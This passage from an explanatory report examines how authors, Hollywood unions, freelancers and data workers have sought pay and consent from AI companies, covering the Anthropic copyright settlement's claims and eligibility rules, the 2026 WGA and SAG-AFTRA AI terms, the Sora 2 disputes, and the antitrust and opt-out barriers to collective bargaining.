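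An equal split between author and publisher can bring a large sum to a company with thousands of books. Bloomsbury announced that the settlement covered 14,087 of its titles, and Writer Beware calculated that half of $3,000 for each would bring the company about $21 million. That estimate ignores deductions and any titles whose rights have gone back to authors, but it explains why many authors resented the arrangement. Publishers can reply that contracts commonly divide the proceeds of copyright suits equally. Some publishers also handled the registration that made a book eligible.

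The law professor Lea Bishop made a more serious objection. Bishop argued that publishers might have no right to any of the money, and alleged that they had gained influence over the distribution plan through an undisclosed agreement to share legal fees with the authors' lawyers. The Authors Guild disputed this account. The judge refused to let Bishop speak at the hearing because Bishop was not a class member. The judge later overruled the objection and found that the lawyers had represented the class adequately.

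At least one publisher gave up its share voluntarily. According to Faisal, Wizards of the Coast is passing about $1.2 million to the writers of some 400 Dungeons & Dragons books that it owns outright. Those writers had no claim to the money under the settlement because they didn't own the books.

### How 91 percent of the books found a claimant

Members of a class action can win money and never collect it, because someone has to file a claim form. The usual claim rate is about 10 percent. In the case against Anthropic, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books, or 91.3 percent, by April 16, 2026.

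The size of the payment surely helped, since people are more likely to complete a form for $3,000 than for a few dollars. Existing organizations also helped a great deal. The company administering the settlement collected addresses from the Authors Guild, other writers' groups and more than 170 publishers, and sent notices to 594,945 potential class members. It appears to have reached at least one possible owner for 99.5 percent of the books.

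The claim rate was only about 54 percent on March 19, eleven days before the deadline. The Authors Guild had been reminding authors to claim, an effort its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls an "aggressive push." The reminders helped authors as a group but reduced payments to those who had already claimed, because the settlement divides unclaimed money among the books with claims. If claims had stopped in March, each of those books would have earned about $5,202 after the final deductions, instead of $3,127.

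The Guild published its guidance for anyone to read, and offered members free legal help with their claims. Olson thought large associations rely on selective incentives like this help. The class action relieved organizations of the most expensive task, suing, but they were still needed for guidance and help with claims, which they could provide fairly cheaply.

The 91.3 percent figure counts books, so it is a poor measure of how many authors took part. A book counted in full if either its author or its publisher claimed it. Bloomsbury's list made up almost 3 percent of the total, so a few large publishers filing near the deadline could account for much of the late increase. The March filing recorded 99,450 claims for 264,809 books, or about 2.7 books per claim, but none of these figures separates authors from publishers.

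An author who did not file a claim can still receive a share if the publisher filed one, according to the Authors Guild. But under the settlement's official guidance, as quoted by Writer Beware, an owner who cannot be found or does not respond to reasonable efforts to contact them forfeits their share.

### The books that did not qualify

Anthropic had downloaded about seven million pirated copies, roughly fifteen times the number of books in the settlement. Some of the difference may come from duplicates, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) attributes most of it to foreign works and works without a US copyright registration.

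A book needed an ISBN, the standard identification number for books, or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic downloaded from LibGen in June 2021 and from PiLiMi in July and August 2022. Four invented books, all of them in the LibGen download, show how the registration rule works:

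| Published | Registered | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | January 2020 | Yes |
| May 2021 | July 2021 | Yes, because it was within three months |
| March 2012 | January 2020 | No, because it was more than five years later |
| March 2018 | September 2022 | No, because Anthropic already had the book |

Alsup had legal reasons for these limits, which excluded most of the pirated books. Timely registration entitles an owner to statutory damages, and courts presume that a registration made within five years of publication is valid, so nobody had to prove ownership and financial loss book by book. If the class had included unregistered books, those individual questions might have prevented him from certifying it, leaving scattered authors to sue separately.

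The payouts are good evidence that legal rights matter independently of organization. Two equally unorganized novelists whose books Anthropic downloaded on the same day could receive $3,127 and nothing, depending on whether someone, often at the publisher, had registered the copyright years earlier. Some authors discovered that their publishers had never registered their books, despite contracts requiring it. Macmillan admitted that this was largely its own mistake and promised to pay affected authors what they would have received. The Authors Guild suggests that authors at other publishers may be able to sue for breach of contract.

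Foreign books could qualify if someone had registered them in the United States. The International Authors Forum's *An important message from our US member NWU regarding the Anthropic settlement* said that works in any language were eligible, but warned that authors outside the United States were unlikely to hear about the settlement. Foreign owners also have less reason to register their works, because American law lets them sue without registering.

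Excluded authors could not object to the settlement, because the judge held that only class members had standing, but they kept their right to sue Anthropic. That right is worth little to most of them, because without statutory damages they might recover no more than the price of one copy. They also face copyright law's three-year time limit, which many courts count from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the copying.

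### Authors who sued on their own

Owners of eligible books could leave the settlement and keep their claims, but only 350 did so in time, covering 1,802 books. Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who left have since filed joined lawsuits. They want juries to decide damages for each plaintiff, up to the $150,000 maximum. Authors Alliance mentions separate suits by the journalist John Carreyrou and the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul.

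Leaving the class to sue separately is a gamble. For an author who owns all the rights in one book, a 1-in-48 chance of winning $150,000 is worth about as much as the $3,127 settlement payment, before legal costs. But an author could win and still receive only $750, less than a quarter of the settlement payment. Leaving makes most sense for someone with several books and a lawyer willing to work for a share of the award. People who can find such a lawyer may need a class action less than others do.

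Those who did nothing stayed in the class, even if they had not understood the choice. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel missed the February 2026 deadline for leaving. She told the court that she speaks Spanish and could not understand the notice, that nobody had provided a translation, and that a stroke had delayed her further. The judge let Esquivel and her nephew, who is also her co-author, leave late. The judge refused a similar request from Donald Passman, a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer, because the administrator had mailed three notices to his correct address.

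### What the settlement did not cover

The class gave up its claims over Anthropic's downloading and copying of the listed books up to August 25, 2025. It kept any claims over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company does later, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement did not give Anthropic a license to use the books in future or commit it to asking for one. If other judges agree with Alsup about training, Anthropic could lawfully buy a single copy of a new novel, scan it and train on it, and the author would receive only the royalty on that sale.

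Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them. This may have little effect on its products, because the company stated in the settlement that none of its commercially released language models was trained on the two collections.

Several objectors also asked for a licensing scheme, credit when a model draws on a book, a ban on training with scanned books, and even the deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín replied that these demands went beyond what the settlement could provide. Warner, by contrast, had gotten Suno to commit to replacing its models and limiting downloads. Warner had a catalog that Suno could license for its next product, while the class could trade only past claims because its lawyers had no power to license anyone's future books. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic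 copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors considered the money small compensation for a continuing threat.

The class also leaves behind no permanent organization that could negotiate with Anthropic over future models. The law firms will be better prepared for the next dispute, and they already represent people suing other AI companies. In Galanter's terms, the lawyers are the repeat players, and they choose their next case partly by how much it is likely to pay.

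## What Hollywood's unions and studios won on AI

Hollywood's writers and actors, unlike book authors, have permanent organizations that can call a strike. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents film and television actors as well as recording artists. But these unions can oblige only their members' employers to bargain. In Hollywood, those employers are the studios and streaming services, which negotiate together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. A Hollywood strike directly costs AI developers little, and the contracts that end strikes do not bind the developers.

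The unions reach developers mainly through the studios, which buy AI tools and own the scripts and films that developers want for training. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios asking them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. It has since supported The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI in court briefs. The WGA can usually only make requests and support others' lawsuits, because the studios own the copyrights and decide whether to sue.

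SAG-AFTRA has made at least one agreement directly with a developer. According to its own timeline, the union signed with Ethovox, which was building an AI voice model, in October 2024, on terms that included the union's AI protections. Ethovox presumably saw some advantage in having the union's approval.

### The 2023 strikes

In 2023 the writers struck for 148 days and the actors for 118. The studios had said it was too early to settle terms on AI and wanted to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). After the strikes, both unions had terms on AI.

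The writers' terms concern pay and credit. Text from an AI model does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers, and cannot require writers to use AI. But the contract does not stop studios from training AI on scripts they own. The WGA only reserved the right to argue that such training is illegal or breaks the contract.

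The actors won rules on digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Studios generally needed consent to use one, with some large exceptions. For instance, a studio could use a replica without consent to dub an actor's performance into another language. Studios also had to notify the union and bargain with it if they wanted to use a wholly invented AI performer.

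### What writers got for training licenses

The writers' next contract took effect in May 2026, without a strike. It has one new AI clause (WGA, 2026). If a studio licenses writers' material for AI training, it must notify the union in writing and meet to discuss the license if the union asks. The discussion can cover "remuneration, if any."

The duty applies only if all of these conditions hold:

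- The studio gets paid for the license.
- The company receiving it is not affiliated with the studio.
- The license is for training a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public.

A studio that trains an internal model on its scripts therefore has no duty to give notice under this clause. Amazon MGM Studios apparently wouldn't either if it gave its scripts to its parent company, which develops AI models. The clause also doesn't require notice before the studio signs or set any other deadline, so the developer may already have the scripts by the time the union asks for a meeting.

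The union had wanted much more. John August, a co-chair of its negotiating committee, said before the talks that there had to be "some payment for training and AI outputs," according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. He accepted that the studios owned the copyrights, but argued that writers normally get a share when studios reuse their work. ArcaMax reported a vaguer formal demand, to "expand" the union's existing protections, so it is hard to know how firmly its negotiators insisted on payment.

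Another urgent problem for the writers was their union's health fund, which rising medical costs and a shortage of work had strained. The WGA describes the fund as a key focus of the talks and projects that the contract will bring it at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. A union can threaten only one strike at a time, and many members would probably have struck over their health insurance sooner than over licenses that studios had hardly begun to sell. None of this proves that writers gave up AI payments in exchange for health coverage.

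The clause is still useful because the writers should learn about the licenses it covers without going to court. They could then make a specific demand in the next contract talks, in 2030. The musicians' union, by contrast, is suing two record labels partly to find out which recordings the labels licensed to AI companies.

### Synthetic actors and replicas of strikers

SAG-AFTRA's new contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Its main AI terms concern "synthetics," which look like real people but are not recognizable as a specific person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who attracted wide publicity in 2025.

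Before the talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly Tax," under which a production using a synthetic performer would pay a union fund what it would have paid a human for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the studios would not consider it, because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

The studios agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If they break these commitments, the union can take them to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed a human actor's pay for the role, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

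A producer also has to show that the synthetic performer is better than a digital replica of a real actor. This matters because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic can. If a producer says a stunt is too dangerous for a human, for instance, the union can answer that a replica of a paid actor could perform it safely.

The contract does not define "significant additional value," so its effect will depend on how arbitrators interpret the phrase. If a role would pay a human $10,000, a studio using a synthetic performer would owe $10,000 under the Tilly Tax and save nothing on wages. Under the actual contract, a studio with a one-in-four chance of losing in arbitration would face the same average cost only if the award were $40,000. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month. For a producer with a crew waiting, that delay may be a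 stronger deterrent than the damages.

The contract also bans studios from using an actor's digital replica during a strike. Without the ban, a studio might have finished a film using replicas of striking actors, so this term, unlike the other AI terms, protects the union's bargaining power. The ban applies where the use would need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work, so it may not prevent small changes to scenes already filmed.

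The table compares the 2026 terms with the earlier rules. The degrees are the same ones used for AI developers, but here they describe what studios conceded.

| Subject | Rule from 2023 | Rule from 2026 | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing scripts for AI training | No specific duty to tell the union | Written notice, and a meeting on request | Notice and consultation |
| Licensing performances for AI training | No specific duty to tell the union | Written notice, and a meeting on request | Notice and consultation |
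| Synthetics in human roles | Notice and bargaining | The same, plus the value test and possible damages | Consultation, with possible payment |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Ban where the actor's consent is needed | Consent |
| Dubbing with a replica | No consent needed | Consent, for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027 | Consent |
| Replicas that the studio did not make itself | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, a minimum daily rate and residuals | Payment |

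Actors got stronger terms for future work, whether done by them or with their replicas, than for old performances that studios license to AI developers. A strike cannot withhold those old performances.

### Who voted for the contracts

Writers and actors both approved their contracts easily, but most members did not vote. Writers voted 4,282 to 456 (90.4 percent) in favor. Their union has more than 11,000 members, so turnout was at most 43 percent. About 9,000 had voted on the 2023 contract, according to Screen Daily. Among actors, 91.4 percent voted in favor on a turnout of 19.25 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. That means fewer than 18 percent of eligible members voted for the contract.

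These figures are weak evidence that members don't care about AI. The 2023 vote came after months without work, while the 2026 contracts were reached without a strike and seemed certain to pass, so one more vote would not have changed the result. Members also voted on the whole package, so a writer worried about health insurance might have approved it despite disliking the AI clause. Crabtree-Ireland said that members felt more secure than in 2023 but still had "a very, very strong concern about AI," according to Newswav's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*.

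Low turnout shows that a union can get terms for its members without most of them taking part, as Olson would have expected. The risk is that studios will take the turnout as a sign that members would not support a strike in 2030. A strike authorization vote would be a much better test of that support.

### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA also represents performers who provide voices and movements for video games. They struck against major game companies from July 2024 until June 2025, and by the end AI was the main issue. Members ratified a new contract in July 2025, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers its AI terms the notable change. The companies must get a performer's consent for a digital replica and disclose how they plan to use it. Performers can also suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

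The game performers were on strike for far longer than the film actors had been in 2023, and most of them were much less famous. Their gains suggest that a union doesn't need stars to win consent rules if it can keep a strike going. A year later, film actors got a similar protection against replacement by replicas without striking. The studios may have found it hard to refuse something the game companies had already accepted, or they may have wanted to avoid another strike. Either way, the film actors probably benefited from a strike by other members of their union.

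### OpenAI's Sora 2

Hollywood's most direct confrontation with an AI developer was over Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app that OpenAI launched on September 30, 2025. It involved no strike. At launch, users could put copyrighted characters in their videos unless the owner objected, but Sora was supposed to depict living people only if they had opted in.

#### Copyrighted characters

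The app quickly filled with clips of characters from shows such as *South Park* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. On October 3, after three days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the characters' owners more control through a system closer to opt-in. He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who let people use their characters. Cartoon Brew describes the change as a response to criticism from Hollywood and other rights holders.

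The Motion Picture Association, the major studios' trade group, objected publicly on October 6. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), it complained that OpenAI had only promised more control "soon" and insisted that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job. The statement came after Altman's post, so it cannot have caused the change, though studios may have complained privately before then.

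Copyright law better explains OpenAI's speed. Whether training on a film is fair use remains disputed, but a video that plainly shows SpongeBob is much easier to sue over. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said that many such videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was inviting "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits," according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). The association also has only a few members, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. Each could afford to sue alone, so OpenAI had reason to worry even if they never acted together.

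#### Living actors

SAG-AFTRA got OpenAI to enforce Sora's existing opt-in rule for living people after users managed to generate videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not opted in. Cranston told the union, and on October 20 he, the union, OpenAI and the leading talent agencies issued a joint statement. SAG-AFTRA said that OpenAI had apologized and promised stronger safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

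The rule covered everyone, not just union members, so non-members got its protection for free. But enforcement partly depended on complaints, and Crabtree-Ireland argued that owners could not feasibly find every use of their material, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). Finding those uses would be even harder for a private person with no agent or union to help.

#### Dead celebrities

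Sora's users also made videos of dead people, including Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and the children's television host Fred Rogers. Some showed King stealing from a grocery store or acting out racial stereotypes. After King's estate complained, the estate and OpenAI announced on October 16 that the company had blocked videos of him. OpenAI cited free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said families should ultimately have control, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. The company also let representatives of other dead figures request the same block.

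The dead therefore had only an opt-out, rather than the opt-in that living people had, so those without an active estate were largely unprotected. Even famous families responded in different ways. Zelda Williams, Robin Williams's daughter, publicly begged fans to stop sending her videos of her father.

#### Disney's deal and the end of Sora

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In return for the license, Disney was to receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, instead of a cash fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). This would have been an odd kind of payment, since only Disney was putting in cash.

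The Disney partnership collapsed three months later, when OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it was closing Sora. The app went offline on April 26. No money had changed hands between the companies, a source told Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reports that downloads had fallen sharply by January and cites an internal memo saying that OpenAI needed the computing power for more important work. Hollywood's objections do not seem to have been the main reason for the closure.

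Sora may return as a tool for filmmakers. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks to pass it to a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. The two sides had not agreed on terms.

A studio that signed a deal like Disney's today might not have to tell the writers' union. The new notice clause applies when a studio licenses scripts for training, whereas Disney's deal let users generate videos of its characters. August had asked for payment for AI outputs as well as training, and the clause does not settle much of that question.

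### Strikes, legal rights and fame

Strike power best explains the terms that studios and game companies accepted after strikes, because the studios had wanted to postpone discussing AI. It probably also influenced the 2026 contracts. Before those talks, the writers' chief negotiator, Ellen Stutzman, said she hoped the studios had learned from the 148-day strike. Falling production may have weakened the threat of another strike, since a strike costs a studio less when it is making fewer shows. This could be one reason the unions got notice of training licenses but no guaranteed pay.

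The threat of a strike cannot explain much of what happened with Sora, because SAG-AFTRA had no members to call out of OpenAI. The law gave performers more leverage. In 2024 California passed two laws on digital replicas. One restricts vague contract terms that let companies replace a living performer's work, and the other requires consent for certain replicas of dead celebrities. The governor signed both at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters, which suggests that the union was closely involved. Some of the performers' legal leverage may therefore have come from being organized.

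But OpenAI launched Sora without asking the estates of dead celebrities, even though the second law was already in force, and it acted on King only after his estate complained. The estate was well prepared to complain because it had defended his image in court for decades. In a 1982 case over plastic busts of King, Georgia's supreme court ruled that a person's right to control the commercial use of their likeness survives death.

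Fame surely helped King's estate and Cranston get attention quickly. But OpenAI also offered the same opt-out to other estates and said that its stronger safeguards would protect people who weren't famous. If it had cared only about publicity, it could have blocked only videos of those two men. OpenAI closed the app six months later, so it is unknown whether it would have kept enforcing those rules once the press lost interest.

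The studios have since faced a similar dispute with ByteDance, the Chinese company that launched the video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. About a week after the launch, the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that often precedes a lawsuit. It was the association's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). With OpenAI, the association had started with a public statement, perhaps because Altman had already promised to change the policy.

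## Why freelancers and data workers rarely bargain with AI companies

Freelancers and data workers have not had much success getting AI companies to negotiate. Hollywood's writers and actors can at least strike against the studios, but a cover illustrator, translator or copywriter usually works for many clients and has no union contract with any of them. AI developers need the people who label training data and rate models' answers, but many of these people work for an outsourcing firm or through a website that treats them as contractors.

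### What AI has done to freelance work

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after October 2022, when a company launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. Comics are a useful comparison because a character has to look the same in every panel, which the generator could not manage reliably. Soon after the launch, AI produced about 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of new comics.

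Illustrators who did not use AI uploaded 10.1 percent less than expected from a comparison with comic artists. The drop was 14.3 percent among those who linked to paid subscriptions or other commercial pages. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. The study measures uploads and attention rather than income, and it would understate the damage if AI hurt comic artists too.

Surveys collect direct reports about money but are less reliable. In 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators. Of these, 46 percent said they had lost work because a client used generative AI, up from 32 percent a year earlier, according to 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. Among those who could estimate the loss, four in ten put it at £5,000 or more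 over 12 months. Of the illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60 percent said they had lost work to AI. The association warned against blaming AI for everything, because a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets have also hurt illustrators.

People who have lost work have more reason to answer such surveys, and the associations that run them are often campaigning for new laws. Losing some work to AI also doesn't always mean earning less. In a survey of about 600 British photographers, 58 percent had lost work to AI, yet reported incomes had risen 10 percent, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Japanese surveys that asked about income rather than lost work got lower figures, about 12 percent in The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* and 22 percent in The Asia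 Business Daily's *AI Impact*, which covers a spring 2026 survey of about 300 visual creators.

Studies of the wider workforce find smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish administrative records and found no effect on earnings or hours. This is compatible with losses among freelancers. A publisher can stop commissioning illustrations without dismissing anyone, so freelancers may lose work well before employees lose pay.

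Older research on online freelancing is consistent with this. A 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, described in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings after new AI tools came out in 2022. A later study by Demirci and colleagues, summarized in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could do fell 21 percent relative to postings for more manual jobs. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI has helped some freelancers in technical work while hurting those who work mainly with language.

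Translators have faced automation the longest. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) reports that translator employment fell in parts of the United States that adopted Google Translate more heavily. Translators' share of American jobs is now almost 20 percent below its peak, according to the Financial Times's *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

Freelancers who keep their clients may see their work change. Clients had asked 36 percent of the British illustrators to copy, alter or redraw AI-generated images. In ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), 35 percent of 573 respondents said that a client, colleague or employer required them to use AI, nearly double the previous year's figure. Using AI may not raise their income for long. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, suggests that once clients use the same tools, they base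 the price on the shorter time the work takes with AI.

A voice actor can also lose work to a copy of their own voice. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two actors in New York, sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They allege that the buyers promised to limit how they used the recordings and that the AI company Lovo then sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their copyright claims but allowed claims under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws.

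### Data workers and the firms between them and developers

Evidence about data workers is scarcer, partly because confidentiality agreements stop many of them from saying which model they worked on. In January 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label violent and sexual text. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered its other costs.

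Pay is higher in the United States but still fairly low. The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour. The sample was small, and the survey came from groups trying to organize these workers, so the results may not represent the whole workforce. The survey probably also missed the lawyers, doctors and programmers whom developers now hire to judge specialized answers, often at much higher rates.

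### What stands in the way of bargaining

#### Small stakes

The amount a freelancer could get for training rights is often much smaller than what they could lose. Reuters reported in 2024 that the image host Photobucket was discussing prices of 5 cents to $1 a photo with AI companies. At those prices, an illustrator with 1,000 pictures would receive $50 to $1,000, which might not cover a lawyer's fee for reading the license.

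The same illustrator could be losing £5,000 a year in commissions, but copyright law may not compensate for that loss. In the case against Anthropic, Judge Alsup rejected the argument that competition from AI-generated books counts as harm even when those books copy nothing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. Judge Chhabria was more sympathetic to it in the case against Meta. If other courts follow Chhabria, freelancers will be able to sue for much more.

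#### No common employer

An AI developer is usually not a freelancer's client, so it has no duty to bargain and no current contract to lose. Data workers often share an employer or platform, but the developer can replace that company. In January 2023, after a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union, some people who rated Google's search results for a subsidiary of the contractor Appen got a raise from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. A year later, Google ended its contract with Appen. Google said it was making its supplier arrangements more efficient, and the raise may have played no part in the decision. But the raters' union had no contract with Google that could have stopped it from dropping Appen.

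#### Unregistered works

American creators generally can't claim statutory damages unless they register their works in time. Registration is a bigger burden for illustrators than for novelists because illustrators make far more works. At the 2025 basic online fee of $45, registering 1,000 published pictures separately would cost $45,000. Photographers can register up to 750 published photos in one $55 application.

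The US Copyright Office has a small-claims tribunal that can award limited statutory damages even for works registered late. But an AI company that receives a claim can opt out within 60 days, leaving the illustrator who filed it to bring an ordinary lawsuit.

#### Fear of losing clients

Freelancers rarely have a contract that protects them if they complain publicly. The Freelance's *Unlawful use of creators' content by Big Tech must end* reports that a writer for the magazine publisher Condé Nast criticized its 2024 deal with OpenAI only anonymously, for fear of professional reprisals. Data workers have similar worries. In September 2025, Wired reported that the contractor GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that their employer had retaliated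 against them for organizing.

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers are more vulnerable than employees to losing skills by relying on AI, because they lack the institutions that protect employees. A freelancer who depends on AI to meet a client's deadline cannot easily boycott the company that makes it.

### When negotiating together is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal regardless of whether the price is fair. Freelancers count as separate businesses, so if 200 illustrators agree not to license their pictures for less than $5 each, courts could treat them as a price-fixing cartel. Employees can make a similar agreement through a union because Congress exempted ordinary union activity from antitrust law.

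In the leading case, about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused in 1983 to take new clients until the city raised their hourly fees. The city gave in within weeks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then took the lawyers' association to court, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices.

American law has become somewhat less clear since then. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could strike for higher pay even if they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about pay for their labor. In January 2025 the FTC took a similar view of gig workers in a policy statement. But the statement does not bind courts, and private companies can also sue, for three times their losses. An illustrator who licenses finished pictures also looks more like a business selling a product than a worker selling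 labor.

Freelancers can still sue and lobby together, and under certain conditions they can license their work through a shared body. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the blanket licenses sold by the music societies ASCAP and BMI were not automatically illegal, because a license to millions of songs was a product that no songwriter could sell alone. Songwriters also remained free to make their own deals. A voluntary, non-exclusive license for illustrations would therefore be legally safer than a boycott, though it would put less pressure on developers.

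In *AI's Unique Threat to Musicians*, Schmitz (2025) supports the Protect Working Musicians Act, a bill that would let musicians negotiate jointly with streaming services and, in the version introduced in 2023, with AI developers. Schmitz writes that a 1984 labor board ruling barred musicians from unionizing. That claim is too broad, since the American Federation of Musicians bargains with the major labels over session work.

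The European Commission's 2022 guidelines are more permissive. They apply to people who work for themselves, have no employees and rely mainly on their own labor. Some of these people are close enough to employees that their collective agreements on pay and conditions fall outside the EU's ban on cartels:

- people who earn at least half their work income from one client;
- people who work side by side with the client's employees;
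- people who work through a digital labor platform.

The Commission also said it would not act against collective agreements that other solo workers make with a much stronger client, such as one with at least ten staff or annual turnover above €2 million. It gave similar assurances about agreements that authors and performers make under the EU's copyright directive.

A German data worker on a labeling platform could therefore join others in asking for higher pay with little legal risk. An illustrator who wants to license old pictures to a developer is less clearly protected, because the EU guidelines cover working conditions and exclude people whose business consists merely of exploiting assets. The guidelines also don't require companies to negotiate, and freelancers still have to find and persuade one another to organize.

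### Why opting out costs the individual

Under an opt-out, every creator has to object separately. An illustrator who wants to keep every picture out of AI training would have to do roughly the following:

1. Find out who has used the pictures. A few datasets are public and searchable, but most developers don't publish a list of what they trained on.
2. Edit a file called robots.txt on their own website to turn away each company's crawler by name, then add new crawlers as they appear. Some website builders don't let customers edit the file, and crawlers can ignore it.
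3. Check the settings of every social network and portfolio site they use. In 2025 Meta let users in the European Union object to AI training on their public posts, but most Americans had no equivalent right.
4. Ask publishers, bookshops, reviewers and fans who have posted the pictures to block crawlers too.
5. Fill in developers' own forms for anything left over. OpenAI's form for artists in 2023 asked them to submit the images they wanted excluded.

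If a form takes two minutes per picture, excluding 1,000 pictures from one developer's training would take about 33 hours. OpenAI announced a simpler tool, Media Manager, in May 2024 and aimed to have it ready by 2025, but missed that target.

The fourth step may be the hardest for a cover illustrator, since a cover is meant to appear wherever people sell or discuss the book. One training dataset contained the cover of Chris Haughton's picture book *A Bit Lost* 88 times, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. Blocking every crawler from Haughton's own site would not have removed the copies on other sites.

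Even a perfect opt-out affects only future models. A developer cannot simply delete a picture's influence from a finished model or recall models that the public has already downloaded. Opting out also doesn't protect an artist's style. Haughton got the image generator Midjourney to draw "a squirrel in the style of Chris Haughton."

European law allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved the right in a suitable way, such as by machine-readable means. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit whose dataset included one of his photos. He pointed out that the terms of the stock-photo site hosting the photo banned automated downloads. A Hamburg appeals court ruled against him in December 2025 because it thought the ban, written in ordinary English, was not machine-readable when LAION copied the photo in 2021.

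### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023, three visual artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. They alleged that the defendants, Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, had trained on billions of images without permission, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The major labels sued Suno more than a year later.

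In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had not registered their works. Andersen had registered hers, so she could continue. The artists filed a new complaint with more plaintiffs and added the start-up Runway as a defendant.

In August 2024 Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. According to NYU JIPEL, he found it plausible that a model could itself be an infringing copy, and that distributing it could amount to distributing the artists' works. Both theories depend on the model containing the works in some form, which the artists still have to prove.

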